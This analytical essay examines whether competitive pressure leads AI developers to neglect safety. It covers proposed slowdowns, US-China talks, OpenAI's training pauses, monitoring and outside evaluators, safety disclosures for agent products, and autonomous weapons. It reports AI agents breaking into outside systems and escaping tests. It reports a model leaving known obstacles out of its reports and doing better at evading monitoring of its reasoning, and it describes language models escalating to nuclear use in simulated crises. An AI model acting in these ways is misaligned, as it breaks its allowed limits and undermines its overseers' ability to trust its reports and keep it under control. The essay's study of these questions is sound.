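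But companies can voice support without acting on it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an interest in a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. Karpf accepts that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the companies should police themselves. His objection gives a reason to distrust Amodei's motives, but it doesn't explain why rivals who were behind would agree. They may share Amodei's fears, or expect that nobody will hold them to their word.

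Amodei thinks competition can also reward safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the same practices. If so, safety helps a company recruit, and the models' assumption that it is purely a handicap is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it too, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei's only evidence is his own account, and the practices that attract engineers may not be the ones that prevent a disaster.

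ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own model over safety and security. In the game, this is a reasonable position for someone who thinks carelessness does a company more harm than good, but a developer who considered the danger small might say the same. The delay is some evidence that Meta will give up time for safety, but a single delay can't show whether it would do so when a rival was about to overtake it.

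President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A larger prize does make carelessness more attractive. If the prize in the two-player game were 300 instead of 100, carelessness would always be the better choice up to a risk of about 28%, compared with 18.75%, and the upper threshold would rise from about 43% to 53%. But Trump's argument holds only if the winner can control what it has built. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, argued in an NBC interview that uncontrollable systems could be dangerous whichever country develops them first (The Indian Express, 2026).

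By the end of November, Amodei had concluded that voluntary restraint wasn't enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argued in the second part of his essay that one noncompliant company could endanger the public, and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Assurances between the other developers can't solve the problem of one that isn't worried about the risks.

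He still opposed stopping altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### The United States and China

An agreement among American companies would not end competition with China. Amodei believes that American developers can slow down somewhat because, although they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, they can protect that lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of American models.

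These measures might give American companies time for safety work, but they also give China a reason to distrust the proposal. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called it an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers. If Chinese developers see a slowdown as a way to keep them behind, proposing one could increase the hostility that makes a race dangerous.

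In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analysed a different bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The side that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, with both sides doing better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. Amodei's proposal resembles this bargain only slightly, since China would be asked to cooperate on safety while being denied more of the technology.

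The United States and China have at least begun to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The plan was to hold the next exchange by November.

The dialogue is evidence against the assumption that the two countries are too hostile to cooperate at all. But neither government has used it to announce a limit on AI development, so it provides little of the assurance needed in the middle range of the game. The IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Preparation would be useful even if the governments currently disagree about the risk,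 because verification methods take time to develop and the governments might want one quickly after a serious accident.

### Pachocki's proposed limit

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the July letter, called for developers to agree on limits that none would exceed until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Altman endorsed the idea and, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, wanted developers to establish shared norms for evaluating their models.

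Pachocki's proposed limit is conditional on other companies accepting it, and Anthropic's pledge has been similarly conditional since February. Exame (2026) notes that OpenAI released two new models five days before his essay and began offering a version of one of them in ChatGPT the day after it. These releases didn't contradict his proposal, because the systems that worried OpenAI's staff most were still unreleased. But they show that a company can call for a common limit without giving anything up until the limit exists.

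Rivals also need a way to tell whether someone has crossed the limit. Pachocki suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI measured a logarithmic version on a fixed sample of its own code and got about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks unknown new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't propose this as the limit.

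Companies can't compare such figures unless they test their models on the same data, and at present each uses its own. Perplexity measured after the first stage of training also misses later improvements, so a developer could stop that stage at the agreed value, report it honestly, and then make the model much more capable through further training. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measurements under a common standard. The companies would have to agree on that standard before any of them could check whether the others were keeping to the limit.

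## Are safety efforts ignored in practice?

The best evidence of how often developers neglect safety is what people have done so far, because theoretical models of competition can't measure it. The claim that safety work will be ignored covers three groups: companies that train the most capable models, companies that build agent products on top of those models, and the organisations and people who use them. These groups have different skills, budgets and reasons to care, so we can't infer one group's behaviour from another's.

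Most of the evidence about developers concerns OpenAI, whose models have been involved in more known incidents than any other company's. OpenAI has also published a good deal about its response, so readers can compare what it promised with what it did.

### Warnings before the break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures. Independent researchers also told the reporters they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal communications and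 others that would have exposed users' chat logs, and said the company at first disregarded their reports.

OpenAI did some monitoring. In August it explained that it had focused on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. The employees' warning was about how much monitoring was enough, and the executives prioritized the release date.

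Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, which he said had poor security and careless training practices. If he is right, other developers could do better under the same competitive pressure. But Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned and blamed the culture of the whole industry. According to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Robinson thinks AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that new rules alone won't fix this. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture but that even people there underestimate the problem. Robinson's account deserves some weight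 because he worked on the reports, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees.

### How shortcuts become normal

An organisation can also neglect safety without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped.

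Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, judged it tolerable and kept flying. When later flights came back with damaged seals, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that each decision had seemed reasonable given the one before.

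The shuttle had flown 24 missions safely before the disaster. If each flight had a 20% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be only about 0.5%, so the record was good evidence that the risk was lower. But if the risk was 2% per flight, the chance would be about 62%. It therefore takes a much longer safe record to rule out rare failures than frequent ones.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. He argued that companies let agents act on unreliable output from language models and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. The programmer Simon Willison has made a similar argument about coding agents. He admits that he routinely runs them without approving each action, although he knows the risks, and he sees the fact that nothing has gone wrong for him yet as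 part of the problem.

The emails at OpenAI don't fit Vaughan's account very well, because the executives cited a deadline, not a reassuring record. An episode from the spring of 2026 fits better. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and the company didn't disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Like NASA's engineers, the company was judging a new problem partly by its similarity to earlier ones. But one decision about disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers had stopped worrying about such behaviour.

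### What OpenAI changed during its pauses

OpenAI twice stopped training models it wanted to sell, which is the best evidence against the claim that developers ignore safety. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped using its most capable models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it was secure enough. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release.

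OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI took days to notice the attack in July, and now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

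The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. If the monitored work accounted for a third of OpenAI's total computing, monitoring would add less than 7% to that total.

The restrictions slowed OpenAI's work on Astra-class models more than its work overall. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure systems, the computing power it allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Its allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI acknowledges that the restrictions didn't halt all research. This is a reasonable result for someone who wants to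 contain a dangerous model, but disappointing for someone who hoped that a pause would give safety researchers time to catch up with the whole field.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had said in August that it was installing controls that would stop any single compromised program from giving a model this access. Either the work was unfinished or the controls didn't cover this kind of error.

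Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The agents didn't find an easy way out that also hid their activity from the monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

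Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, found more weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

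By November OpenAI was training its most capable models without live internet access and monitoring them in most other uses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before going on sale. The company now prepares safety cases and admits these requirements slow its releases.

Anthropic changed its position during the same summer. On 19 August, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a pause. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it did so after its models broke into real organisations.

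### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope or how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

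The replacement doesn't seem to have solved both problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also from thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model and a cheaper one released with it. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which is already on sale, on most tests of whether they behaved as intended. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, a fault similar to one that had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared them with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model could still be an improvement on the shelved GPT-6.1.

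GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both results are worrying because OpenAI relies on monitoring and testing to decide whether a model is safe. OpenAI published these results, so it wasn't ignoring them, but it decided they weren't serious enough to prevent a release.

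### More people, but how many?

OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment, measured in documented workweeks, rose by 77% from January to September 2026. The increase came partly from new employees and partly from researchers who moved from other work. The growth sped up after the July break-in.

The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how much safety work there was in January, because it could describe an increase from 100 workweeks to 177 or from 1,000 to 1,770. But OpenAI says that safety and alignment gained more workweeks than any other major research area. If that area was no larger than average in January, its share of researchers' time almost certainly rose too.

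Even if people spend a larger share of their time on safety, safety might not make up a larger share of the work. OpenAI's researchers now use large numbers of agents, and a measure based on workweeks includes only people's time. If teams that make models more capable get more help from agents than safety teams do, capabilities work could still grow faster.

That summer, OpenAI also broke up Preparedness, one of its best-known safety teams, which had tested whether the company's models could help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI moved the team's work into other groups as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 covers both dangers, so the tests continued. But testers spread across several groups may find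 it harder to oppose a release than a single team with its own leader would.

### Did OpenAI act before harm or after it?

A company that acts on safety only after an accident isn't ignoring it, but it acts too late to help the people harmed in that accident. The table shows what preceded OpenAI's main safety measures.

| What OpenAI did | What came before it | Had its models already harmed outsiders? |
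|---|---|---|
| Let outsiders test models before release, starting with GPT-4 | Plans to release a more capable model | No known case |
| Moved Astra into more secure systems in August 2026 | Early evidence of dangerous hacking ability | Yes, but not Astra |
| Paused some training for two weeks in the summer | The same evidence and the Hugging Face break-in | Yes |
| Began regular reports on misbehaviour in September | Press reports about incidents it hadn't disclosed | Yes |
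| Paused training for 11 days from 20 September | A model's limited access to the internet | Yes, in earlier incidents |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Unsatisfactory results in its own tests | Yes, but not GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI acted earlier on models it was about to sell than on models it was using internally. According to OpenAI, outside organisations tested GPT-5 before release for dangers such as deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, where employees had pointed out gaps in the company's monitoring.

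Outsiders did examine some internal models before July. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, those models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the developers monitored them. So at least some developers were paying attention to this danger months before the break-in. The review didn't prevent the break-in, but METR could only advise.

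When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that "at this level of capability, safety has to become our top priority" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). "Has to become" suggests that safety wasn't the top priority before.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, about nine weeks later, OpenAI announced its first agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do:

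- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a second assessment will examine its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

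In thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* nine days after Altman's pledge. The paper provides a more detailed standard, and its recommendations were available before OpenAI signed the agreements.

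| What GovAI recommends | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Access similar to an employee's | Selected models, data, documents and staff, agreed separately for each project |
| Continuous assessment | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce, which may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Detailed public reports at least every three months | Two reports from Apollo; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
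| Assessment of how the developer monitors its agents | Part of Apollo's work, and a METR assessment whose scope isn't yet settled |
| Assessment of agents' permissions and security controls | Not the main subject of any of the four agreements |
| Assessment of whether models behave as intended | The main subject of most of the work |

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI, under publication rules that give them some independence. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

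METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour that included incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, says that while he worked there he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, and that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. All three had worked closely on METR's report about the break-in, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. They may be right about the agreements, but they also have a personal dispute with the company.

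OpenAI has practical reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can read every message may see customers' data, trade secrets or security flaws that an attacker could use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls these agreements a pilot and sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The company links the agreements to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September and which includes a commitment to independent assessments. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but Altman's pledge was more demanding, and OpenAI hasn't explained whether or when it will provide the access he promised.

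This case doesn't support the claim that companies completely ignore their safety promises. OpenAI arranged real assessments by capable organisations within about two months, though no law required it to. But when it turned the pledge into contracts, it kept control over what the evaluators could see. The public can easily miss a shortfall like this because the headline is still that independent evaluators are working inside OpenAI.

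### Makers of agent products

Many agents come from companies that don't train their own models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It has 45 entries for each agent, such as its price, the tools it can use and whether anyone can stop it in an emergency. The index has no public information for 135 of the 240 entries about safety.

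No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries. If 135 of these were safety entries, then 56% of the safety entries were empty, compared with about 8% of the others. Companies described their agents in detail but published much less about whether the agents were safe.

AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than of the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train frontier models. Of all 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders.

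Missing information doesn't prove that a company did no safety work. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They read documents and tried demonstrations but didn't test the agents. They invited each company to correct its entry, but only 23% had replied by publication, and only four companies made substantive comments. A company might keep good test results private for fear of lawsuits or because the results reveal how its product works.

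But a company with impressive safety results usually has a reason to advertise them, so silence is some evidence that the results are poor or don't exist. Silence is weaker evidence for products sold to businesses, because a large customer can ask for test results privately before signing a contract. The index also predates the incidents of summer 2026, which may have led companies to test or publish more.

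The way companies build agents makes it easier to neglect safety. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a product maker may assume that the model's developer has dealt with safety. But the developer can't test every product built on its model, and some safeguards are clearly the product maker's job. Replit, for example, controlled the permissions that let its agent delete a customer's database, and could have restricted them beforehand.

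### The organisations and people who use agents

There is much less evidence about users. Claude Code users approve most of the agent's permission requests, though most of those requests are harmless. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has blamed a rise in cyber incidents on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. The behaviour he describes resembles normalisation of deviance. If organisations tolerate known weaknesses in ordinary software, they may well tolerate them in agents too.

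The centre also issued guidance on AI agents in August, after several had taken unauthorised actions. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* lists the guidance's main recommendations, which include limiting agents' permissions, keeping secure logs, giving each agent its own identity and denying it network access by default. We can't tell from the guidance how many organisations follow it.

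Some organisations are willing to pay for controls on AI agents. FIOR, a British start-up that sells software for blocking unauthorised actions by agents, had made its first sales by November. Its founder says many companies have told him they can't take advantage of AI until they trust the controls on their agents. But he has a commercial interest in saying so, and a few early sales don't show what most organisations do.

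Users often have a stronger reason than developers to be careful, because they suffer directly when an agent deletes their data. PocketOS, for example, lost its own database, while the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked belonged to somebody else. But users have less incentive to be careful when the harm would fall on others, as it would if a hospital's agent entered the wrong dose for a patient, or when they don't know about the danger until something goes wrong.

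A researcher could measure how many organisations neglect safety by choosing some at random and checking their AI agents' test results, permissions, logs and fallbacks. Until someone does, any estimate is mostly a guess.

### Do companies adopt only safety measures that pay?

Companies may keep safety measures that also improve the product and drop those that only cost money. Training models on people's feedback fits this pattern because it can improve both safety and the product. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The training also made answers more truthful.

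Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also made commercial sense, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. So did Anthropic's auto mode, which interrupts users less often than asking them to approve each action. Companies have sometimes dropped safety measures that brought them no such benefit. Uber removed the second employee from its test cars before the death in Tempe, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

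OpenAI's new monitoring is an exception. It uses a lot of computing power, and customers gain nothing they would notice from the monitoring of models in training. A spokesperson said the company won't pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In November it charged 20% less per unit of text for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Yet by then it had extended the monitoring to more uses instead of dropping it. Waymo's pause on freeway trips, which cost the company fares, is another exception.

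Companies also neglect measures that would clearly improve their products. Customers want their conversations to stay private, but researchers who found flaws that could expose ChatGPT users' chat logs say OpenAI initially disregarded their findings. Managers can overlook a worthwhile fix because they are busy, underestimate the danger or don't trust the person reporting it.

OpenAI may have adopted the monitoring because another break-in would drive away customers and lead to more lawsuits like the one California filed in November. Someone could therefore argue that the monitoring fits the pattern. But almost any safety measure might prevent a scandal, so if avoiding one counts as improving the product, the pattern no longer predicts which measures companies will drop. If only benefits that customers notice when they use the product count, the monitoring is a clear exception.

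This exception is recent, though. OpenAI announced the monitoring in August 2026, while the Hugging Face break-in was still in the news, and safety measures are easiest to defend just after an accident. Vaughan's account suggests that the pressure to weaken them will grow if a year or two passes without another accident. Whether the embedded evaluators stay will be an earlier test, because Apollo's agreement lasts only four months. Customers won't notice if the evaluators leave.

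## Is restraint possible with weapons?

An army that waits for human approval can lose a battle to one that doesn't. Hospitals and software companies rarely face competition that harsh, so if governments can refrain from giving software control of weapons, restraint should be possible in many civilian tasks too. Failure with weapons wouldn't rule out civilian restraint, because governments could still make hospitals test their AI agents.

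The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The US Navy has used one since 1980. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can detect an incoming missile, aim and fire on its own.

### Why armies want autonomous weapons

Ships carry the Phalanx, an automated gun, because people may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. If a missile flies at 900 metres a second and a ship first detects it 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 28 seconds to identify it and shoot it down.

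An enemy can also jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator. Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam drones, so engineers have given some drones software that follows a target for the last part of the flight after the link fails. Autonomy also lets an army use more weapons at once. A country with 500 drone pilots can fly about 500 drones if each drone needs its own pilot, but 10,000 if one person can supervise 20. Even a government that dislikes such weapons may build them for fear that a rival will have them first. The developers in the two-player game face the same pressure, but a government that falls behind might lose a war.

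These arguments are much stronger for some tasks than for others. A ship's crew has no time to debate each incoming missile, but a commander choosing which building to bomb often has minutes or hours. Human operators can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable, as both sides in Ukraine do, although the cable limits the drones' range and can snag or break.

Critics reply that autonomous weapons will attack the wrong targets, could escalate a conflict before anyone understands what is happening, and will leave nobody clearly responsible for their mistakes. Defenders answer that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, so it might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. That is possible, but much harder to test than Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers, because police keep records of crashes and there is no reliable count of mistaken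 attacks.

### The Patriot deaths

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they killed Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April they killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. A British military inquiry found that the criteria were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed as well. The battery was working without its full communications equipment, so its crew couldn't easily check with anyone who had a wider view of the airspace. The crew had the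 authority not to fire, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

In the second case, the system misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes what happened next. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case they had to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, even though nobody had decided to shoot.

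In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It reported that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at coalition forces, and that none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot radars had so many opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft that even a very low error rate could lead to deaths. The board recommended giving operators more control.

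Removing the Patriots would have left troops exposed to the missiles, so the deaths are a better argument for safety work than for a ban. Narrower criteria and working communications might have saved the Tornado's crew. The deaths also illustrate the problem of responsibility, because the soldiers fired at the Tornado but other people had written the criteria, designed the training and sent the battery out without its communications equipment. A state remains responsible for what its forces do, whatever weapons they use, but that doesn't give any one of these people a strong personal reason to be careful.

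### Language models in simulated crises

Knight Capital's router did its damage before the firm understood what was happening. Two armed systems that react to each other could similarly start firing over a misread manoeuvre before their commanders understood why. No outside body can halt a battle the way a stock exchange can suspend trading in a falling share.

Nobody has seen this happen in a real war, so researchers have run simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models lead eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for easing tensions to 60 for using nuclear weapons. They tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no crisis,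 an invasion or a cyberattack.

All five models tended to escalate, even in the scenario with no initial crisis, where GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Most models rarely launched nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was among the most violent and unpredictable, which suggests this training helps.

Newer models have not clearly been more restrained. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and published the results in February 2026 as *AI Arms and Influence*. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no fixed end but far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

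The 95% figure is not an estimate of the chance that an AI adviser would start a nuclear war. The models had no indication that real people would be harmed, the researchers had included nuclear weapons among the options, and models learn partly from novels and strategy books in which crises get worse. Neither study compared the models with people playing the same games, and people also take risks in games that they wouldn't take in office.

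*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared people with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts and teams simulated by the models agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Together, the studies are a good reason not to let these models make military decisions alone. They are less informative about the more likely arrangement, in which a model advises an officer. The result would then depend on how often the officer rejects bad advice, and research on automation bias gives reason to worry that officers would accept too much of it.

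### What governments have agreed

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In 2018 the United States told other governments that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, and that people could exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon.

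The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires developers to test them under realistic conditions and senior officials to review most new types before development and again before use. Some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those protecting ships from missiles, are exempt from the senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. The waiver is a weak point because war creates both urgent needs and pressure to cut testing.

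Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. Both countries also gave up little by making it, because neither had announced any wish to let software launch a nuclear attack. But it is a rare case in which the two main rivals in AI publicly accepted the same limit.

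Wider talks have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules.

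*UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that the talks ended early on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest.

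After more than a decade of discussing autonomous weapons, governments will now draft a text, but any country can still block it. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states called for negotiations. They could write a treaty outside the current process, as governments did for landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since Russia invaded Ukraine.

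### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

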